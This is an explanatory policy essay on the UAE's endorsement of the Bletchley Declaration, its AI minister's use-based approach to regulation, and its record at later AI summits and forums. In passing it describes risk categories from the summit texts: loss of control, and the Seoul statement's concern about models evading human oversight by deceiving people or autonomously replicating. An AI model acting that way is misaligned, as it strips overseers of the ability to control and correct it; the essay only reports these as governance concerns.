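# The United Arab Emirates and the Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety

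## The Bletchley summit and what the declaration asks of a country

On 1 November 2023, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), twenty-seven other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a short statement on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and on how governments should cooperate in managing them. They endorsed it at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for artificial intelligence, represented his country. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo, describes the text as the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. The declaration has no legal force, which leaves open what an endorsing government could reasonably be expected to do about it.

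### The summit and the UAE's seat

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the summit to discuss the most capable AI models of the day. The UK government's guidance for participants, *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023), focused on two dangers. One was misuse, such as using a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system departs from the values and intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. Britain wanted other forums to deal with bias, misinformation and mass automation.

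About 150 people attended the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included ministers, academics, campaigners and executives from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and China's Alibaba and Tencent. On the first day they split into eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do.

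The host wanted a small number of countries that had already given the subject some thought. The UAE had had a minister for AI since 2017, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, had built its own language models, called Falcon. Two days before the summit, *Why we should take Sunak's AI summit seriously* (2023), a commentary in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, argued that Falcon's performance alone earned the country its place. In Arab News' *Experts hail Gulf involvement in groundbreaking AI agreement* (2023), Eric Xing, who heads Abu Dhabi's AI university, said the Gulf was now a contributor to the technology as well as a consumer of it. These are local views, and the British guidance gives only a general criterion, without explaining why particular countries were invited.

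The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists TII in its own right under academia and civil society, although TII develops models, as the companies on the list do. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with ties to the state, does not appear.

It is unclear what Al Olama told the other delegates. Duncan's report for The National, *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI*, includes photographs of Al Olama at Bletchley Park, one with the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, but does not quote him. The UK government's official notes of the first day's discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023), name the chairs, none of whom came from the UAE, and attribute no remarks to individual delegates.

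### The text

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with the benefits of AI for health, education, food security and climate. It then covers the harms of systems already in use, and the countries affirm that fairness, privacy, transparency, human oversight and several related matters need attention. Britain had meant to leave most of these subjects to others. Their inclusion probably reflects the other delegations' priorities, since the chair's summary records disagreement about which risks should come first.

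The declaration's fourth paragraph defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes narrower systems, built for a single kind of task, if they have similarly advanced capabilities that could cause harm. The definition is relative, with no threshold for size, computing power or test scores. A model can therefore stop qualifying simply because better ones appear, and a government that would rather not count a local model as frontier AI can argue that it doesn't qualify. This matters for the UAE because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a given version of Falcon is frontier AI.

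In the same paragraph, the countries warn that substantial danger may come from deliberate misuse, or from unintended problems of control when a model does not act as people intend. They say these risks arise partly because the models' capabilities are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and add that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. They accept that the most significant capabilities of these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

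This was strong language for a group that included China, the United States, India and Saudi Arabia, and it went somewhat further than the evidence discussed at the summit. The roundtable on misuse concluded that the models of 2023 made attacks "slightly easier" for unskilled people. The roundtable on loss of control found that current models posed no existential risk, but that too little was known to rule one out in future models. The governments endorsed a statement about potential harm, which a state could accept without believing that any existing system was catastrophically dangerous.

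Under the declaration, developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. The countries also encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. Duncan reported this as a commitment by developers, but the declaration only encourages it, and no developer was a party to the declaration. The UAE is unusual in that its government is itself a developer, through TII, so in encouraging developers to be transparent it was partly addressing itself.

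The declaration does not mention open release, which lets anyone download and modify a model, though delegates discussed it. Participants in one roundtable noted that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is out, even if it turns out to be dangerous, but they acknowledged that openness helps research. TII publishes Falcon models this way, so a clause restricting open release would have directly affected the UAE.

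The declaration sets a two-part agenda for states. The scientific part is to identify the risks that countries share and build a common, evidence-based understanding of them, updated as models improve. The policy part is for each country to build "risk-based policies" for frontier AI. These include more transparency from private developers, ways of measuring and testing models, and the public sector's own capability and research. The countries also promise to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, keep up a global dialogue and meet again in 2024.

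### How much the wording binds

Most of the declaration's verbs commit a government to very little. A government that "affirms" or "recognises" something is stating a belief, and one that "encourages" something is asking others to act. The strongest verb is "resolve", which appears four times, always about cooperation: working together on AI risks in general, intensifying cooperation on frontier risks, supporting the research network and sustaining the dialogue. None of the four has a deadline, a budget or a reporting duty.

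The declaration's qualifiers weaken its commitments further. The countries resolve to cooperate on frontier risks to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and each government decides when action is appropriate. The text twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The table lists the main promises. Its last column is an interpretation, because the declaration gives no criteria for judging them.

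| Promise | How binding the wording is | What would count as a state keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks | The agenda "will focus on" it; no date or minimum | Naming experts for joint scientific work; paying for research on these risks and publishing it |
| Build risk-based policies at home | Approaches "may differ" between countries | A published policy on misuse and loss of control in frontier models, beyond general AI ethics |
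| Develop testing tools and public-sector capability | Part of the policy agenda, with no required scale | A public body with the staff and the access to test an advanced model |
| Make developers more transparent | Countries "encourage" what is "context-appropriate" | Developers in the country publishing what they test for and what they find |
| Cooperate and keep meeting | "Resolve", the strongest verb used | Taking part in later summits and in joint research |

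The last promise has the strongest verb but is the easiest to keep, because a government could attend every later summit and still have no one able to test a model.

One clause was especially useful to governments wary of regulation. In it, the countries recognise that they should consider how important it is to govern and regulate AI in a "pro-innovation and proportionate" way, making the most of its benefits while allowing for its risks. They add that this could include classifying AI systems by risk where appropriate. Everyone could endorse this wording without changing course. The European Union, which was then finishing a broad AI law, could see its own approach in it, and so could the United States, which relied largely on voluntary measures, and Al Olama, who preferred rules for particular uses of AI to rules for the technology as a whole.

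Lawyers treated the declaration as voluntary from the start. In *The Bletchley Declaration*, a legal commentary published the same month, O'Keeffe (2023) wrote that it had no real "legislative teeth", though he thought it an important step towards cooperation. The text has no clause on its own legal status, so that reading depends on inference. The United Nations' International Law Commission has been drafting guidance for this kind of case, and the chair of its drafting committee presented that guidance in June 2026. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) explains that the test is whether the participants intended to bind themselves. If they have not said so expressly, one weighs all the indications together, case by case. Members of the committee thought that these should include the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct.

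The Bletchley Declaration is very likely non-binding. A draft Council of Europe table of drafting terms, which is general and provisional, lists "shall", "undertake" and "obligations" as treaty language, and "will" and "commitments" as the language of non-binding texts. The declaration uses neither "shall" nor "undertake", and it has no provisions for entry into force or for settling disputes. The UAE could ignore all of it without breaking international law, though doing so would damage its reputation.

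According to the UK government's summary, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis, but they put this off to later summits.

### Who endorsed it, and whether they signed

Accounts of the summit give the number of endorsers as 27, 28 or 29. The official list for November 2023 names 28 countries, including Britain, and the European Union, for a total of 29. Some of the confusion may come from the UK government's announcement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Its main text refers to 28 countries "as well as the EU", but a summary line at the top includes the EU in a group of 28 convened by Britain. Both counts are correct, because the EU and the 27 countries other than Britain also make 28. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts 29 governments,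 which matches the full list. O'Keeffe's figure of 27, which includes the EU, matches neither the list nor the announcement.

New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU. The British list of confirmed attendees, last updated the day before the summit, includes New Zealand but not Chile, while the original endorsers include Chile but not New Zealand. The British papers contain no explanation for the difference.

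"Endorsed" is a safer word than "signed" for what the UAE did, because the published declaration carries no signatures, though the legal position is the same either way. The page with the declaration has a list headed "the countries represented", and the announcement includes the UAE among the countries "endorsing" it. Newspapers preferred "signed", as in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023). Politicians also used it. Donelan spoke of an agreement "signed by attendees", and Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, told reporters that every nation represented had signed.

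### The safety-testing session of 2 November

The second day produced a separate, more practical agreement that is easy to confuse with the declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) scheduled Sunak to convene a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met her counterparts from other countries to agree next steps.

Sunak's group discussed testing. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UAE was not among them, and TII was not among the ten developers, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and France's Mistral AI.

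These governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that someone other than the developer evaluates frontier models built in their countries, before and after release. The tests were to cover national security, public safety and harm to society. The governments planned to invest in their own testing capability, to share results where they safely could and to work towards common standards. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. The statement also contains hedges ("depending on their circumstances", "will plan to"), but it is far more specific than the declaration about what a government should do.

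The statement gives no reason for the selection. Having a home-grown model cannot have been the only criterion, or the UAE would have had a fair claim to inclusion. Sunak called the group "like-minded governments", which suggests that political alignment mattered. China was missing too. Its vice minister endorsed the declaration on the Wednesday, but the news site Rappler reported that China was absent on the Thursday and did not join the testing agreement.

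All the countries at the summit, including the UAE, supported another outcome of the second day, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Sunak, every country committed to nominate experts for it, which gave the UAE one concrete task alongside the declaration's general ones. The UAE had made no promise on government testing of models beyond the declaration's loose wording about tools and public capability, although the testing group said it would look to bring in more countries.

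## What the UAE has argued about governing AI

Al Olama has spoken about governing AI to very different audiences, and he can sound like an advocate of urgent regulation in one speech and a critic of it in the next. But from 2023 to 2026 he argued fairly consistently that governments should regulate specific uses of AI, such as in cars, hospitals or weapons, rather than the technology as a whole. This approach, called use-based regulation, fits some parts of the Bletchley Declaration well and others poorly.

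### Rules for uses

On 11 October 2023, three weeks before the summit, Al Olama spoke at the Dubai Assembly for Generative AI, a conference of officials and experts. Cabral, in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*, quotes him as saying that waiting 20 years to govern AI would be "too late". In the same talk he said: "You can't govern AI. It is impossible." His reason was that AI "is not one tool or capability". A self-driving car, he said, needs very different governance from a large language model or a computer vision system, which interprets images.

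The organiser's own account, Dubai Future Foundation's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, helps to reconcile the two statements. In it, the minister, who was also the foundation's deputy managing director, calls the global discussion on AI governance "a non-starter" and proposes that governments "govern the use cases" instead. He also urged countries to reach a consensus on AI sooner than they had on climate change. He therefore considered rules for AI applications urgent, but thought a single regime for everything called AI was impossible.

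There is a good case for this. A road-safety authority can already recognise a dangerous car and take it off the road, and a medicines regulator knows how to read a clinical trial. Neither needs a legal definition of AI, which is hard to write and soon goes out of date. The same vision software might sort holiday photographs or steer a lorry, and a single rule for the software would be too strict for the photographs or too lax for the lorry. A small state can also give the work to agencies it already has.

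General-purpose models are harder to regulate by use. A language model has thousands of uses, and a person who asks one for help with a pathogen has no licence that a regulator could revoke, as a hospital or a carmaker does. Al Olama's own examples include both self-driving cars, which are a use of AI, and large language models, which are a type of AI. If language models need their own rules, as he implied, then somebody has to regulate at least one kind of AI as a technology.

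### The printing press

It is unclear what Al Olama said at Bletchley Park, although Emirati state media or the Arabic press may have reported some of it. The Dubai talk and a speech he gave four weeks after the summit are better evidence of his thinking at the time.

In that speech, on 28 November at the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi, he warned against too much regulation. "We overregulated a technology, which was the printing press," he said, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*. In his telling, three groups persuaded the Ottoman sultan Selim I to keep the press out. Calligraphers feared for their jobs. Religious scholars feared that people would print false versions of the Quran, which he compared to misinformation. The sultan's advisers did not know what the press would do, and suggested banning it, watching what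 happened to other societies and then reconsidering. He said the Middle East went without printing for 200 years and lost its lead in learning.

The speech simplifies the history. Historians dispute how far a ban existed, and Jewish presses were operating in Istanbul in Selim's time. The analogy can still hold because it is about incentives. People with something to lose from a technology will ask the state to stop it, and the state will find their reasons respectable. If it agrees, the harm falls on a later generation that has no say in the decision. Policymakers in a region where people remember falling behind have reason to take this seriously.

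The story of the printing press is a weaker guide to frontier AI. A ban is an extreme form of regulation, and nobody at Bletchley Park proposed one. The story is therefore evidence against prohibition but has little bearing on testing models before release, which the declaration calls on developers to do. A society that adopted the press too quickly could also correct its mistakes over decades, whereas the serious, even catastrophic, harm described in the declaration may leave no time for correction. That harm could also cross borders, so a country that did not adopt AI would not be safe from it.

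Like the advisers' argument, the declaration starts from how little anyone knows about the technology. Al Olama mocked a ban based on ignorance less than a month after endorsing the declaration, which treats ignorance as a reason for caution. The two positions are compatible, since the declaration calls for research and evaluation in response. But a listener in Abu Dhabi would have come away thinking that fear of the unknown is mainly a mistake.

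In the same speech, Al Olama said governments had to protect people from a private sector that must compete to survive, and he wanted officials trained to regulate well. For workers he proposed "three Rs": reskill those whose jobs disappear, retool those who stay, and let those too old to retrain retire early. He said less about the AI safety risks discussed at Bletchley than about job losses.

### How well this fits the declaration

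Use-based regulation is easy to defend on the declaration's wording alone, because the text leaves each country to choose its own approach. The declaration also mentions classifying AI by risk, and use is an obvious basis for that. The European Union's AI law classifies most systems by use, although it adds separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Al Olama also shared some of the alarm expressed in the declaration. In October 2023 he said that the range of dangers was too enormous to pinpoint, and that those ahead of the regulators had the means to cause widespread damage.

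The UAE AI minister's preferred order of work was also close to that of the declaration, whose agenda pairs shared learning with national policy. In a discussion at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he said that officials needed to educate themselves first and that countries could not regulate AI in isolation, as reported in GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*.

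The case against regulating only the uses of AI starts from the declaration's view that the danger lies in what a model can do, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Planning a biological attack, for example, is already a crime, so another rule against that misuse would add little. A model that refuses to assist, or a decision not to release it, might help, and both are up to the developer. Rules on use are even less suited to loss of control, which could begin on a developer's own computers before any hospital, bank or carmaker has bought the system. A government that regulated only uses could not intervene before TII published a new version of Falcon or recall it afterwards.

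Al Olama defended his own job in an interview reported by Gordon and Murray (2023) in *UAE’s AI industry is benefiting from visa restrictions elsewhere*. He said that governments had created ministers for energy, aviation and telecommunications as each became important, and that AI now touched every part of life. Aviation is an awkward precedent for someone who wants to regulate only how AI is used, because aviation authorities certify the aircraft itself before an airline flies it, as well as regulating how the airline operates.

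The case against seems stronger on substance. Use-based rules do not contradict the declaration, but they leave out the part of the problem it was mainly written to address. A state could consistently hold both positions if it also had a way to check the models themselves, such as mandatory tests or a public body able to run those tests. Al Olama did not propose anything of this kind in his 2023 remarks.

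### The official position of 2024

By the autumn of 2024, Al Olama was telling different audiences rather different things. On 11 September he told entrepreneurs at a Dubai technology festival that "technocrats and bureaucrats like myself" would not determine the future of AI (Combs, 2024, *Dubai's tech experts, not technocrats, will decide AI's future, says minister*). He said the government's job was to enable the entrepreneurs.

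Five weeks later, at a World Economic Forum meeting in the same city, he said governments had no time to wait for AI to "get out of hand". He compared AI with social media, which he said he thought was already a problem by 2007 or 2008, though governments were only now discussing solutions (Alomar, 2024, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*). He wanted regulation to be proactive this time, and mentioned national and international security. The speeches don't strictly conflict, because a government can let companies decide what to build and still set limits on it, but he didn't propose a particular limit when he gave the warning.

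The country's formal policy dates from the same weeks. Al Olama's office wrote it with the office of the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy to reinfore its global leadership* (2024), and the Cabinet approved it in October. The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) is largely a foreign-policy document, and its core is a list of five points:

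- The UAE takes part in international forums that shape standards for AI.
- It wants transparency, and "checkpoints within AI tools" that let governments check compliance with ethical standards and hold violators to account.
- It supports international alliances for governing, securing and developing AI.
- It supports international rules that hold nations accountable for developing AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations", along with the safety of applications and the protection of personal data.
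- It uses AI and joint research to promote peace and stability.

The checkpoints are the most surprising item because building them into the tool is closer to regulating the technology than to regulating its uses, and goes further than anything in Al Olama's 2023 speeches. The policy does not explain the term. A checkpoint could be a safety test before release, a log that inspectors can read, or a way for the state to supervise a system's output. These would have very different consequences, and only the first is close to what the declaration asks of developers.

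The clause on accountable nations is narrower and easier to interpret. It depends on intent, so it would cover a state that built an AI cyberweapon, but not a developer whose model helped a terrorist or one that lost control of its own system. Britain had put those last two dangers at the centre of the summit.

The policy then sets out six principles under the acronym ACCESS: advancement, collaboration, community, ethics, sustainability and safety. Advancement means building research centres, data centres and home-grown models, and the policy names G42 and TII among the organisations doing so. Collaboration covers joint research and common standards. Under community, the policy presents TII's open release of Falcon as a contribution to the world's AI researchers. It does not mention the risk that a released model cannot be withdrawn. Ethics refers to an earlier set of national guidelines,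 with principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability. The text refers to eight such principles but lists nine. Sustainability covers the climate and data centres' energy use.

The safety passage is only a few sentences long. As evidence of the UAE's commitment, it cites the creation of a national Cybersecurity Council and membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a group of countries that support the G7's voluntary guidelines for advanced AI. Both are relevant to AI safety in a broad sense, and the Hiroshima guidelines concern developers of advanced models. But a cybersecurity council protects a country's networks, and the policy gives it no role in examining what a model can do. The passage does not mention biological misuse, loss of control or testing before release, and the term "frontier AI" does not appear anywhere in the document.

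Bletchley and Seoul, where the second summit took place in May, do not appear either. The omission may not mean much, because the introduction mostly lists groups that the UAE or its institutions belong to, and a summit is not a group. But the list also includes United Nations meetings and a global digital agreement. The government set out its international position on AI ten months after endorsing the declaration, and did not include that endorsement.

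### Gradual restriction, and the Geneva speech

Other Emirati officials have sometimes come closer to the summit's concerns. Aletihad's *UAE participates at ‘Global Conference on AI, Security, and Ethics’ in Geneva* (2025) reports that Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister whose office helped to write the policy, warned about non-state actors' growing access to critical technologies, which is at least close to the problem of misuse. Aletihad also reported that the trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, called in October 2025 for "guardrails to mitigate the risks" alongside faster innovation.

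Al Olama gave his fullest account of how the UAE regulates AI in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, during India's AI summit. According to an automatic transcript, Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026), he said that no single model of regulation suits everyone and that no country will get it right at the first attempt. He gave the example of ChatGPT, which a European country he declined to name had banned in the same month that the UAE's Cabinet decided to embrace it. If harm appeared, he said, the UAE would apply "gradual restriction rather than going from zero to 100". He also said that countries of the UAE's size "can't bully large companies".

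This is a sensible way to handle a chatbot, whose faults tend to appear early and in minor forms. It requires visible harm and time to respond, and social media, Al Olama's favourite example of failure, shows how slow the response can be even then. He repeated that example in New Delhi and argued for constant assessment as the remedy, but a catastrophic risk may have no early, mild stage to assess. The point about bullying is persuasive for American companies, whose products and chips the UAE wants, but it doesn't explain why the state could not set testing rules for TII, which it owns.

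On 6 July 2026, the UAE's AI minister addressed the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. He said AI had to be accessible to "the many ... not just the few" to keep it from becoming tyrannical. The National (2026) reported that he also wanted infrastructure spread around the world and an independent judiciary, so that bodies like the United Nations could shape the technology. He gave no details of what this judiciary would do. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* presented the speech in its headline as a call for guardrails, but neither article quotes him using that word.

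The state news agency's account, published as Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026), instead emphasised Al Olama's call for a shift from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes", and from individual AI models to "integrated ecosystems" of governments, critical sectors and society. This is the Dubai argument of 2023 in more diplomatic language. At the same event, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had taken a position closer to the Bletchley Declaration than Al Olama's, although Al Olama had endorsed the declaration. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared methods of evaluating them.

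Of all the uses of AI, Al Olama has most clearly wanted international limits on its use in weapons. In October 2023, he raised the danger of military drones going wrong. Three years later, he said the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*).

His view of international institutions seems to have changed most. In 2023 he dismissed the global discussion as a non-starter, but by 2026 he wanted the United Nations to help shape AI, with a judiciary to support it. His main worry also changed, from the region falling behind again to a few countries and companies holding the technology. The UAE's own position may explain part of this. In New Delhi he counted the country among the "haves" and offered it as a meeting place for rival powers, a role that depends on having a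 global discussion to host. His position on frontier models changed much less. He does not say in any of these reports that developers should have to test such models before releasing them.

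## The UAE's record at later AI summits

The UAE kept the Bletchley promise to continue meeting, which was the easiest one to keep. Three more summits followed by February 2026, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The UAE endorsed a text at each, although the evidence for Paris conflicts. The Seoul text was more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration, but the Paris and New Delhi texts barely mention them.

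| Summit | Text | The UAE | Other governments | Severe risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | 28 countries and the EU in all, including the United States and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Endorsed | 27 countries and the EU in all, without China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight |
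| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | On the French presidency's list, missing from a later one | About 60 countries, including China, without the United States or Britain | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the United States, Britain and China | None |

If the French presidency's list is right, 18 countries endorsed all four texts, and the UAE is the only Arab state among them. Saudi Arabia, Britain and the United States each endorsed all but the Paris text.

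### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the second day, ministers agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the UAE among the statement's endorsers. In the statement, the countries name two frontier AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is the ability to evade human oversight, by manipulating and deceiving people or by "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies itself and adjusts to new conditions without human help.

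The countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds for the level of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. They wanted to prepare proposals with companies, academics and civil society in time for the next summit, in France.

Thresholds of this kind fit badly with use-based regulation, since a government that agrees to help set them has accepted, at least on paper, that the model itself needs attention. Al Olama had not said so in his 2023 speeches. The UAE's endorsement in Seoul is therefore the best evidence in its summit record of a commitment to frontier AI safety. But the endorsement required little of the UAE, since the British announcement describes the threshold work as an "ambition" and the statement has no legal force.

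China sent officials, academics and companies to Seoul and took part in the safety discussions, but it is not listed among the statement's endorsers. The British announcement does not explain why. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria also endorsed the statement, so the UAE's endorsement is weak evidence that it sided with the United States over China.

The Seoul Declaration, a separate text, had far fewer supporters, and the UAE was not one of them. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The same governments had attended Sunak's session on safety testing at Bletchley Park six months earlier, and the group had not grown, although they had said then that they would look to bring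 in more countries.

The Seoul Declaration is fairly general. Its supporters agreed that safety, innovation and inclusivity are related goals and that countries' rules for AI should work together. The UAE's absence made a practical difference because of a companion text, the Seoul Statement of Intent on AI Safety Science, in which the same governments planned a network of AI safety institutes that would share testing methods and information about incidents. The UAE had agreed on what the severe risks were, but it was outside the group organising to test for them. It is not known whether it asked to join. Freshfields observed that the supporters of most of the Seoul texts were Western-allied democracies, which suggests that politics influenced who took part as much as technical ability did.

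The two Seoul texts cause some confusion. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Seoul only 11 signatories, the number for the Seoul Declaration. A reader who relied on that figure would wrongly conclude that the UAE had endorsed nothing there.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was far larger than the first, with more than 1,000 participants, and France changed the summit's theme from safety to what it called action. According to CSIS, this meant in practice adopting AI and investing in it.

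The summit's statement is mainly about access to AI, jobs, market concentration and the environment. The countries commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there and accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". But the only risk they promise to keep addressing is to the integrity of information. They don't mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds, although the Seoul countries had wanted proposals on thresholds for this summit.

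The sources disagree on whether the UAE endorsed this statement. The UAE is on the list that the French presidency issued on the day, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). That list was evidently hurried, since it includes Estonia twice and mixes countries with organisations such as the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. The UAE is also on the tidier list in the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), which has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website includes the UAE too.

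However, a later, designed version of the statement on an Icelandic government site lists 61 countries and omits the UAE, South Africa and the Vatican. This list is longer than the original, so somebody must have added names as well as dropping these three. No public explanation or current French list that would resolve the discrepancy has come to light.

The three copies that include the UAE are weaker evidence than they seem, because they probably all derive from the same French list. The Emirati state news agency's report, published by Aletihad as *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), names China, France and India as signatories and discusses the British and American refusals, but does not state whether the UAE signed. The omission is slightly odd, because the agency covers the country's diplomacy closely.

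The UAE may have withdrawn its name, but a clerical mistake in the later version seems somewhat more likely. The UAE wanted American chips, and the United States had refused to endorse the statement, with Vice President JD Vance warning against "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported. But the UAE's president had been in Paris days earlier, where he and President Emmanuel Macron watched officials sign a framework for cooperation on AI, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025). It is also hard to see why South Africa and the Vatican would have withdrawn for the same reason. The UAE probably endorsed the statement in February 2025, but its place on the final list is unresolved.

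This has limited significance for AI safety, because some of the people most worried about severe risks disliked the statement. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign something so vague. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The American objections were reportedly different and concerned the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. A government could therefore refuse to sign because it wanted stronger safety language or because it wanted fewer international constraints, so an endorsement reveals little about its views on either.

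### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit produced the broadest agreement and the weakest wording on safety. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, including the UAE, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (ThePrint, 2026), published two days after the summit, gave a total of 88, one fewer, so one endorser may have joined late. The United States and Britain returned as signatories, and Russia, Iran and Israel also endorsed the text.

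The declaration devotes two short paragraphs to "Secure and Trusted AI", one of its seven themes. In the first, the countries recognise the importance of "security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. They add that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important. In the second, they recognise the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use.

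The declaration does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", and it omits Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. It refers to "security in AI systems" without saying what governments want security from. The phrase might mean only protecting the software from hackers, which is worthwhile but would not stop a well-protected model from helping someone make a weapon. The declaration also replaces the strong responsibility that the Bletchley Declaration gave developers with a reference to voluntary measures led by industry.

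The UAE deserves little of the blame for this. Nothing public shows what it asked for during the drafting, and a text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran could all accept was never likely to have much substance. Still, the declaration suited Al Olama's approach better than Seoul's thresholds did, because it requires nothing of a government that prefers gradual restriction.

### Washington, the United Nations and Bridgetown

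The summits are only part of the UAE's diplomacy on AI, and its closest relationship is with the United States. On 11 June 2024, three weeks after Seoul, Al Olama said he expected "complete alignment" between the two countries on AI. When Harris asked him about Chinese companies for *'Selective' UAE courting US, not China, on AI* (2024), he replied that the UAE had to be "selective of who we work with". He also expected many discussions about which of the UAE's dealings with others the Americans were comfortable with. Microsoft had just invested $1.5 billion in G42, reportedly after G42 agreed to give up its Chinese partnerships.

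This alignment concerned suppliers and partners. In the interview, Al Olama talked about investment, talent and American limits on chip exports, but not about testing models or severe risks. The alignment also did not extend to every summit text. In Paris, the UAE apparently endorsed a statement that China accepted and the United States, under a new administration, refused.

The relationship had become more formal by 2026. The UAE had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries working on secure supply chains and infrastructure for AI. At the group's second summit, in Washington in June, it joined 35 countries in a Joint Statement on AI Opportunities, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). G42 was part of the delegation. The ministry describes the statement in terms of trust, innovation, supply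 chains and infrastructure. "Secure" here mostly means that friendly countries control the chips and data centres.

Less than a fortnight later, Al Olama represented the UAE's president at the United Nations dialogue in Geneva, according to Al Bayan's *نيابةً عن رئيس الدولة.. عمر سلطان العلماء يشارك في الحوار العالمي* (2026). The two meetings were compatible but had different purposes: Pax Silica is for selected partners, while the dialogue was open even to countries with no AI industry. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). By then, the UAE had been attending such discussions for almost three years.

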